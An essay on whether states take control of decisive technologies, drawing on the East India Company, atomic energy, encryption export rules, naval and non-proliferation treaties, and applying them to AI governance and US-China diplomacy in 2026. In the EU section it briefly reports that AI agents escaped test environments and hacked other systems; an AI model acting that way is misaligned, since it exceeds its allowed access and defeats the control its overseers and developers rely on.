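Many forecasters expect the US government to take control of the leading AI companies if their systems become powerful enough. They reason that no government will leave a decisive source of power in private hands, and that a government can force any company on its territory to comply because it makes the laws and commands the police. According to Segal, officials might fear that AI companies could cut weaker states off from their models in a tax dispute, and that a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or design new weapons.

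A government can control a technology by owning the laboratories, licensing what they make, insisting on seeing it first, or buying so much of it that the makers can't afford to refuse the government's demands. The historical evidence that governments seek some of these powers is much stronger than the evidence that they end up owning everything.

### Leung's model

The most detailed attempt to predict the politics of AI from earlier technologies is a thesis by Leung (2019), *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* It deals with "strategic general-purpose technologies", meaning general-purpose technologies that could create vast wealth and substantially affect national security. Three groups compete over them. The state wants economic growth, military strength and protection from the technology's dangers. Firms want profit. Researchers in universities and non-profit institutes want to pursue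 their research. These aims stay much the same over time, but the means of achieving them pass from one group to another.

At first the state pays for research in universities and government laboratories, because private investors think it too risky. Once products appear, private investment grows rapidly and firms become better than anyone else at improving the technology. Later a few large firms dominate, and governments worry about who else is getting hold of the firms' products. An accident or a case of misuse often prompts legislators to act. By then the state has fallen behind the firms in technical skill, but it still has the sole power to make laws.

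Leung considered seven technologies and studied three of them in the United States: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She left out nuclear technology because its uses were too narrow, so the study omits the most famous example of state control. The model predicts how seven relationships between the three groups should change in each case, and 16 of the 21 results fit. In all three cases, the state tried harder over time to stop firms from spreading the technology abroad. Most of the mismatches arose because researchers or the public protested less often than the model predicted. Aerospace fitted worst because its companies depend on the government as a customer, and even SpaceX competes for NASA contracts.

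These results are a weak test of Leung's model, because she refined it while studying the same cases. Her predictions about AI are a better test. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Leung nevertheless predicted that researchers would lose influence, that lawmakers would constrain AI firms more tightly, and that the state would press the firms to serve national defence. She was right about the researchers, at least at Google, which in February 2025 dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

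Leung predicted growing state control through tools such as export controls, rather than nationalisation. The US government did not take over the industry in any of her three cases.

### The East India Company

The East India Company shows what can happen when a firm acquires the powers of a state. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia, and hired soldiers to protect its trading posts. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes from perhaps 20 million people there. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers.

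Parliament was slow to object. From 1767 the Company paid the government £400,000 a year, and many MPs owned its shares. Then a famine killed millions in Bengal, military costs rose, and in 1772 the Company ran short of cash and asked for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions in the Regulating Act. The directors had to show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue, government and war, and Parliament named the first governor-general and his council.

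In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed handing the East India Company's affairs to seven commissioners. His opponents feared that Fox's friends would control many well-paid posts, and George III got the House of Lords to reject the bill. William Pitt succeeded a year later by asking for less. His India Act set up a Board of Control that could give the Company orders on war, diplomacy and taxation, while the directors kept control of trade and most appointments.

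Parliament ended the Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. It compensated the shareholders well, guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5 per cent paid from Indian taxes. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred its territory and army to the Crown.

The state needed 85 years to take control of the Company, and its largest steps followed a near-bankruptcy and a rebellion. It gained the final say over war and diplomacy in 1784, while the Company still had its own name, officers and shareholders. Formal nationalisation came 74 years later, so an observer watching only for that would have noticed the change of power late.

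### The atomic monopoly

The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and hired companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run the plants, so it never had to take the atomic bomb from a private owner. After the war, Congress had to decide what to do with a project the state already owned.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, one of the precedents Vermeer (2024) examines in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study. The act gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, along with the related technical information. It also banned Americans from exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. President Truman described Americans as "trustees of this new force". The Soviet test of 1949 ended the United States' international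 monopoly, but Vermeer notes that the attitude behind it lasted for years.

At home, the monopoly became an obstacle once officials wanted nuclear power stations. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence. Companies feared that one accident could ruin them, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability at $560 million per accident and committed the government to covering $500 million of that. From 1964 companies could own the fuel as well. The government kept the weapons, although contractors continued to run many of the laboratories and factories that made them.

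So even in the strongest case of state control, the state invited private firms in when it wanted a commercial product that it preferred not to build and sell itself.

### How encryption escaped

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. Until the 1970s, it was almost entirely a government activity in the United States. Then companies began to need secure computer links, and in 1976 academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key.

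The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for cryptography research. It also warned that a conference on the subject would break the rules on arms exports. The press accused it of harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency turned to talks with universities, which agreed to let it review some research. Vermeer thinks this worked for a while because researchers accepted that the government had a legitimate interest.

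That agreement broke down as commercial demand grew. The government classed encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s American companies could usually export only software with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. The 128-bit keys available to Americans had 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many for any computer to try, so foreign customers had good reason to buy from companies outside the United States.

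The rules also failed to stop people from giving encryption away. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the program's code in books, which the export rules didn't cover, and scanned them in Europe. A federal court held that code was protected speech. In 1996 a National Research Council report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and by 2000 the government had abandoned most of the controls.

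The NSA still got some of what it wanted. Apple and Google publicly refused to hand over their users' data, but Leung found that less visible companies, such as those running networks, cooperated with the agency. The failed policy also did lasting harm. Weak "export-grade" encryption survived in technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes connected with it, including in radios used by emergency services.

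### What made control possible

| Case | Physical inputs | Cost of entry | Commercial demand | Visible danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East India Company | Territory, army, London offices | Very high | High | Famine, insolvency, rebellion |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Uranium, reactors, large plants | Very high | Almost none | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Encryption, 1990s | None once the code was public | Low | Growing fast | Mostly hidden from the public |
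| Leading AI models, 2026 | Chips, data centres, electricity | Very high | Very high | Growing, mainly in cybersecurity |

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four causes, but physical inputs seem to matter most to whether a government can take control. The government could fence off a uranium plant, and ministers could summon the East India Company's directors, but nobody could recall the encryption program PGP. High costs also help, because fewer people can afford to develop the technology and the government has fewer to supervise. Commercial demand makes control harder by creating customers and investors who lose money from it. But the Company had plenty of customers and still lost its independence, so demand may only slow a government down.

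Who paid for the technology may also matter. Kim recalls in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that the federal government built a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives during the First World War. Henry Ford tried to buy the factories and lease the dam in 1921. Congress refused, and the site later became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. As with the atomic bomb, the government kept something it had built. It has had much less to do with building the leading AI models, which private investors paid for.

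The Internet is an exception to this pattern, and to the claim that states keep decisive technologies. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation paid for its early development. In Vermeer's account, officials then deliberately handed it over, and in 1995 the foundation stopped funding its own network and left the work to private companies. The engineers who set Internet standards later refused an American request to make lawful wiretapping easier. Officials gave up this power partly because they did not yet see the dangers, and by the time they did, changing the design was expensive.

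Vermeer's fourth comparison is genetic engineering, where researchers made the first rules themselves. They paused some experiments until attendees at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions, which the government then adopted. The risks were mostly technical, and the field was small. Agreement on editing human embryos was much harder to reach, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. AI researchers signed a call for a pause in 2023, but even many of those who signed ignored it.

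Vermeer concludes that controls like those on nuclear technology could suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can track. If the danger is small, private bodies could govern it as they govern the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer suggests building agreement with researchers and companies rather than repeating the fight over encryption.

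At the end of 2026, the first and third descriptions each fit part of the industry. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, which a government can find and inspect. A downloadable model some months behind the leaders is much more like PGP. Washington could therefore take over the leading companies and still have little control over how people use slightly older systems.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the events of 2026

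In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd to expect the government to let a start-up develop superintelligence, and he doubted that companies could keep their secrets from China. The government might work through contracts, as the Pentagon does with Lockheed Martin, rather than nationalise the companies, while the most important researchers moved to a secure site.

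The deadline is still a year or two away, but there is no public sign of such a project. In the first months of 2026 Washington was moving the other way. In a legislative framework published on 20 March, which Ferguson quotes, the White House urged Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The federal centre that tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of only $10 million.

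In April Anthropic restricted the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials began preparing an order on reviewing such models before release, and an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory. On 21 May President Trump postponed signing a later version because he thought it might slow American companies in their race with China.

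Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June. Developers may submit a model for evaluation, and if it passes a classified threshold for cyber capability, they give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The previous draft had allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

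The order still gives officials some influence over private business. The NSA sets the threshold, and the government helps participating companies choose which partners receive a model early. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says the order gives no criteria for this choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an administration could use such powers against companies it had quarrelled with. The Pentagon had already barred its contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic was suing to reverse this.

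All the main American developers had already agreed to let the federal centre test their models, and on the day of the order OpenAI called for such testing to become compulsory. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI was motivated by both real concern and self-interest, since compulsory reviews would be easier for a rich American company than for its cheaper Chinese rivals.

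The administration finished the details of its AI framework by 3 August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News did not reveal them (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a further commitment at the White House covering internal controls, outside audits and security. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, criticizes the commitment for being voluntary and non-binding.

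Trump also answered "I might" when TIME asked whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking. Anthropic had held no such talks as of July.

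These events fit Leung's predictions fairly well. Washington has put more pressure on AI companies to serve national security and has restricted exports of the chips they use. But Congress has not imposed the legal constraints on developers that she expected. State legislators have been more active. Ferguson reports that they introduced around 370 AI measures in the first part of 2026, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers.

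Europe has the strongest legal powers but few leading developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

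The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps within the month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research and so doesn't cover such tests. If the Commission wins that argument, it can punish the companies and keep their products out of Europe, but it still can't take over a laboratory in California.

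### Takeover, partnership or neither

The argument that a government takeover of AI is under way is that access can come before control. Parliament first gained access to the East India Company's correspondence, then took command of its wars eleven years later. Washington now has early access to some models and a say in who else may use them. The rejected draft shows that some officials wanted more, and the dispute with Anthropic shows that the government will punish a company that sets limits on military use. A serious attack using AI could quickly make voluntary reviews compulsory. Some people already want to go further, including Ackerman (2026), who compares AI with weapons of mass destruction in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

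A takeover would be expensive, though, and legally difficult. The constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, more than twice what the United States spent on defence in 2024. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Congress can authorise broader takeovers in wartime. The government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, but then returned them to their owners.

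A lasting partnership would suit the government and companies better. The government would get early warning of dangerous capabilities without having to build them, and companies would get protection and influence over the rules. The partnership could include share ownership. In 2025 the US government bought about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without getting a board seat. A "golden share", which Kim mentions, would let officials veto decisions when public safety was at risk. It could cost almost nothing and give them far more control than a large holding without votes.

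Aerospace is the obvious model for such a partnership, but AI companies depend less on the government than aerospace companies do. They sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so the Pentagon could bar its contractors from using Anthropic without ruining the company. This independence makes the partnership less secure for Washington and gives officials a reason to seek legal powers if a company refuses to cooperate.

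Perhaps neither a takeover nor a partnership will last. The reviews depend on an executive order that the next president can cancel, and Trump signed it less than two weeks after rejecting an earlier version. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution brings demands for sweeping political control, always for similar reasons. Those demands often fail, as they did over encryption. If good models become cheap to run everywhere, supervising a few companies will matter less.

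The relationship between the government and AI companies is currently best described as an informal partnership. The government's influence is growing, but companies still decide what to build and can legally release it without permission. A takeover by 2028 looks unlikely unless there is a war or a disaster that the public blames on AI. The first sign of a takeover would probably be a compulsory review or a government veto over releases, while shareholders still owned the companies.

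## International control of dangerous weapons and technologies

Even if the US government controlled every American AI company, it would have no authority over Chinese ones. Worldwide limits on AI would need the consent of rival states, and with no world government, nobody could make those states keep their word. States have nevertheless accepted common limits on battleships, nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have also rejected ambitious proposals, most famously a 1946 plan for international control of the atomic bomb.

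### Why a victor may bind itself

The broadest agreements have followed the largest wars. The European powers met at Vienna in 1814–15 after defeating Napoleon, the victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, and the victors of the Second founded the United Nations. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked why the strongest victor would accept any rules when it could do as it liked.

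He argues that a leading state has reason to accept limits on its power because its advantage will fade. A state that has just won a great war is usually stronger than it will ever be again. It can dominate the others, withdraw, or set up institutions that suit it and may outlast its lead. Weaker states will join willingly only if the institutions protect them too, so the leading state has to accept limits on its own freedom, such as a duty to consult its allies. This means giving up some gains now in order to need less force later.

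The three settlements lasted very different lengths of time. After 1815 the great powers consulted one another at congresses and avoided war among themselves for almost forty years. In 1919 President Wilson wanted firmer commitments, but the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, and another world war began twenty years later. NATO and the International Monetary Fund, which the United States helped to found in the 1940s, still exist. Ikenberry thinks the last settlement held because the United States was far ahead of its partners, who badly needed its help, and because most of them were democracies. Foreigners can watch a democracy debate its policies and lobby to change them, which makes its promises easier to trust. The Senate's refusal fits this argument poorly, because democratic politics broke Wilson's promise.

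The Soviet Union also stayed outside most of the American-led order. The 1945 settlement lasted among countries friendly to the United States, which China is not. Still, Ikenberry's reasoning suggests when a country leading in AI might offer to accept limits on its own power. If it expected rivals to catch up within a few years, it would have a reason to negotiate rules while it could still shape them. It would have almost no reason to do so if it expected superintelligence to keep it ahead permanently.

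### The Baruch Plan

In 1944, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about it and seek joint control. The two leaders decided to keep it secret. Joint control became a respectable idea after Hiroshima, and early in 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior American diplomat, asked a group of advisers under David Lilienthal for a plan. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, contributed many of the ideas.

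The advisers didn't believe inspectors could police nuclear plants controlled by national governments, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also help make bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving governments only the safe work. Inspectors would not have to guess what a government intended to do with an enrichment plant, because having one would break the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its soil would know that others could seize theirs.

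President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its own bombs only when the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy atomic bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Moscow saw the deal as intrusive foreign inspections in return for an American promise to disarm eventually.

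In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. Talks continued until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites but does not own them.

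Baruch's change to the veto probably did more harm than good. It gave Moscow an easy reason to object, and Acheson thought it pointless because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he might have refused any version of the plan.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied this episode in 2021 for lessons about AI. Hatz reports that they blame the growing Cold War, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy for ending this brief openness to radical proposals. The secrecy, they argue, made it harder for officials to think the problem through and for the two sides to trust each other.

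Like the plans for atomic energy, earlier ambitious plans to put aircraft under international control led only to a modest agency for civilian uses. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that covers Zaidi's book on both technologies, recounts how internationalists between the wars wanted a world air force to keep the peace. The Soviet delegation raised the idea at the Dumbarton Oaks conference in 1944, but the delegates settled for a clause under which states would lend national forces to the Security Council by special agreement. No state has ever signed such an agreement.

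### Battleships

Rival powers had reached a narrower agreement in 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive naval race when the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American warships. The treaty that followed limited the total weight of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five countries also agreed to build almost no new ships of either type for ten years.

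The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. The United States gave up the most, since it could have outbuilt every other navy, but Congress did not want to pay for the ships. The Americans also knew how far they could push Japan, because their codebreakers had learned from Tokyo's telegrams that it would accept six-tenths of the American total, although its delegates were demanding seven-tenths.

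The limits held for battleships, but navies competed by building large cruisers instead, whose numbers were not restricted until another agreement in 1930. The fixed ratio caused more lasting trouble. Many Japanese officers considered it a humiliation, and as they gained influence at home, Japan demanded equality. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and left the system at the end of 1936.

An AI treaty that froze the American and Chinese shares of computing capacity at their 2025 levels would allow China a fifth of the American total, far less than the three-fifths that Japan resented. The United States would also find it harder to hold down spending than it did then, because private investors are paying for most of the AI race and Congress can't end it by refusing to fund it.

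### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, and both worried about who would get the bomb next. China tested one in 1964, and Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the two became tacit partners and began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965. The resulting Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA safeguards. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate about disarmament.

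Benjamin Boudreaux and three colleagues at RAND (2025), whose work Hatz also summarises, contrast this treaty with the Baruch Plan. They argue that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. It also restricted them much less, because it mainly limited other countries. Washington and Moscow did not cap their own missiles until 1972, when they could count each other's silos by satellite. As with the cruisers, both sides then competed in what the agreement left out, by fitting more warheads to each missile.

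### Four conditions

These cases suggest that rivals accept limits when they can check compliance, when neither is far ahead, when they fear the same thing, and when few states have to agree.

| Condition | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Naval treaty, 1922 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | AI, end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking | Required foreign control of plants | Easy, from outside | Inspections of civilian sites | Promising for data centres, poor for research and published models |
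| Rough parity | No | Yes for Britain and the United States | Yes for the superpowers | No |
| Shared fear | Brief | Ruinous cost | Nuclear war and new nuclear states | Partial |
| Few parties | Two that mattered | Five | Two leaders, many followers | Two governments, several companies |

None of the four is a strict requirement. States banned biological weapons in 1972 without any means of checking compliance, though the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, eventually included every country. Joining cost little because manufacturers could develop substitutes, and members made staying out expensive by restricting trade in the chemicals with non-members.

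### Could anyone check an AI agreement?

An AI treaty would probably start with chips, because they are physical and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) examines one approach, which is to set an amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible and verify all specialised AI chips above that level, for example through tracking and on-site inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges such methods feasible in principle but unevenly developed. In a 2023 study that Hatz reviews, Mauricio Baker thought the difficulties could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled, provided that governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips give off no radiation to reveal where they are, and trained models can be copied by anyone, a problem with no nuclear equivalent.

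The history of cruisers and warheads suggests that if a treaty limited developers' chips, they would look for better algorithms, which get more out of the same hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers how inspectors might check limits on research itself. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could focus on a small number of organisations such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Verification would get harder as AI takes over the research, because a secret project would then need fewer people who might reveal it.

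Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how long a pause in AI development could last. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly restarts at once, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because it had been getting 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes. But both countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that restarts after two years needs only 5.7 months.

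The less time the other side has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Gan calculates that once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause, monitoring would cost more than cooperation is worth to at least one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to nearly 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not measurements. Still, the model implies that a five-year pause, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan discusses, would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response or a limit on the growth of computing capacity.

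### Parity, fear and the number of parties

In Gan's model, parity also makes cheating harder to deter. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Near-equals may therefore find it harder to keep to an agreement, even if they can more easily agree on terms that look fair. The superpowers avoided this problem in 1972 because each already had so many warheads that secretly building a few hundred more would not have let it win a war. Parity in AI would not offer the same protection if a small lead could grow into a decisive one.

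The United States and China are not at parity in AI at present, so the effect of parity cannot yet be tested. Trump said in September that the United States leads by at least a year and that the Chinese "want to stop our progress because we're leading", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The leading side now suspects that controls would help its rival catch up, whereas in 1946 the suspicion came from the weaker side, which thought controls would preserve the leader's advantage.

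The US and Chinese governments both worry about attacks on infrastructure, terrorists with biological weapons and AI agents that escape control. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says the technology must stay under human control, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability", meaning some idea of which actions would make both of them less safe. During the Cold War, both sides eventually understood that a first strike would be suicidal, but nobody has yet identified an equivalent for AI. One reason, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, is that the strategic value of AI rises gradually, whereas a state either has a nuclear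 weapon or doesn't.

The small number of parties needed is the most encouraging condition, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover nearly all the leading developers. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, notes that most Cold War arms limits covered only the two largest arsenals, and that China and others who stayed out had forces too small to upset the balance. Smaller AI developers might pose more of a problem, because anyone, including those outside an agreement, can use the models they publish.

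### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson thinks the United States and China should negotiate soon anyway. His June 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when an unrestrained arms race led to the Cuban missile crisis. The superpowers reached a détente, or relaxation of tension, only in the 1970s, partly because the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. Ferguson argues that it is too risky for China to wait. It is behind, it may fear an American cyberattack, and its most obvious way to pre-empt one would be to take control of Taiwan's chip factories.

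He wants the two countries to use their joint dominance to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos away from everyone else, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. He also wants AI companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thinks the United States needs a deal too, because its debts make an arms race hard to afford and it failed to reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force.

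The history Ferguson cites raises a difficulty for his argument, because the Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946 and built a bomb rather than accept limits. Ferguson would answer that Truman's restraint made it safe for Stalin to wait, and that Beijing can't count on the same restraint from Trump. That may give Xi a reason to talk, but it doesn't explain why Trump would concede anything.

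Ferguson's plan to stop the spread of Mythos-level models also has a deadline. He reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and the six-month mark passed in the autumn. A non-proliferation agreement would have to cover models that do not exist yet. Even so, his suggestion has one strong precedent, because the superpowers agreed to limit other countries' nuclear weapons four years before they limited their own.

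### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the first two meetings. The concrete steps came in September, when the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

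The US-China channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Washington had to persuade Beijing that this was not an attack. But as an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident or who will answer. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

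President Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By the American account, Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, reports only a general call by Xi to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Neither promise includes a way to check it, and checking would be hard because software that recommends a target looks much the same as software that chooses one. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips.

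These steps are small, but so were the first Cold War agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and nine years before they agreed to limit their own missiles. If AI develops as fast as many forecasters expect, nine years would be too long to wait for similar limits on AI.

China is also building an institution of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai in July 2025, as a hostile analysis by the American think tank NIPP recounts. Beijing has since inaugurated it with an appeal to poorer countries. The appeal has a real basis. *Silicon Sovereigns* cites a UN finding that the seven rich members of the G7 belonged to all the main international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred countries belonged to none. But an organisation of China's partners without the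 United States cannot limit the American companies that lead in AI.

Britain wants to bring the United States and China into one agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and neither would have to accept a ratio or give up a lead. The compact would therefore be easier to sign than an arms control treaty, but it would restrain them less. The independent checks would matter most, because they could give governments practice in inspecting AI developers before anything more ambitious depends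 on it.

### Would a disaster bring agreement?

Garton Ash (2026), in *History of the Present (three weeks ending 23 August 2026)*, puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent but doubts that even an "AI Hiroshima" would be enough to make governments act. Many people expect governments to act only after a disaster, and a paper he cites from the think tank Chatham House argues that a major crisis will have to come first. He considers even this too optimistic, because companies would still be competing for profit and the United States and China for power, and the disaster would hurt some countries much more than others. He points out that after the real Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took a quarter of a century to come into force.

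History supports the view that a shock alone does not bring about international control. Hiroshima led governments to consider the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed. The wars in Ikenberry's study frightened people, but they also settled which states were strongest and left the losers unable to refuse the winners' terms. An AI disaster would leave both rivals able to refuse. If one country's system caused the disaster and harmed the other, the victim might well suspect an attack and speed up its own AI work.

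But governments have also agreed without a catastrophe. They signed the naval treaty because an arms race was expensive, and the Montreal Protocol after scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer but before the hole had done great harm. The Cuban missile crisis killed few people, but both superpowers knew they had been in the same danger at the same time, and within a year they had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. An AI accident that threatened the United States and China equally, such as an agent that neither could shut down, would be more likely to lead them to an agreement than a far deadlier accident that hit only one of them.

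A political opening created by a crisis might not last long. Lilienthal's advisers wrote their plan in about two months, and the politics had turned against it before the end of the year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) already contains a full draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and sets out stages leading up to the treaty. Governments that wanted to use such an opening would also need tested inspection methods, which take years to develop.

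## What makes a historical inference fail

People who try to predict how an AI treaty would fare keep citing the Baruch Plan, because governments have seriously considered international ownership of a decisive weapon only once. According to Hatz, Zaidi and Dafoe call this the n=1 problem, where n is the number of cases. We can't tell from one failure whether such plans usually fail or this one came at a bad time.

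A few more cases help less than one might expect. Leung studied three American industries, and the government nationalised none of them. But if governments took over 40 per cent of strategic industries, there would still be a 22 per cent chance (0.6³) that three cases picked at random included no takeover. That chance falls below 5 per cent only with six or more cases.

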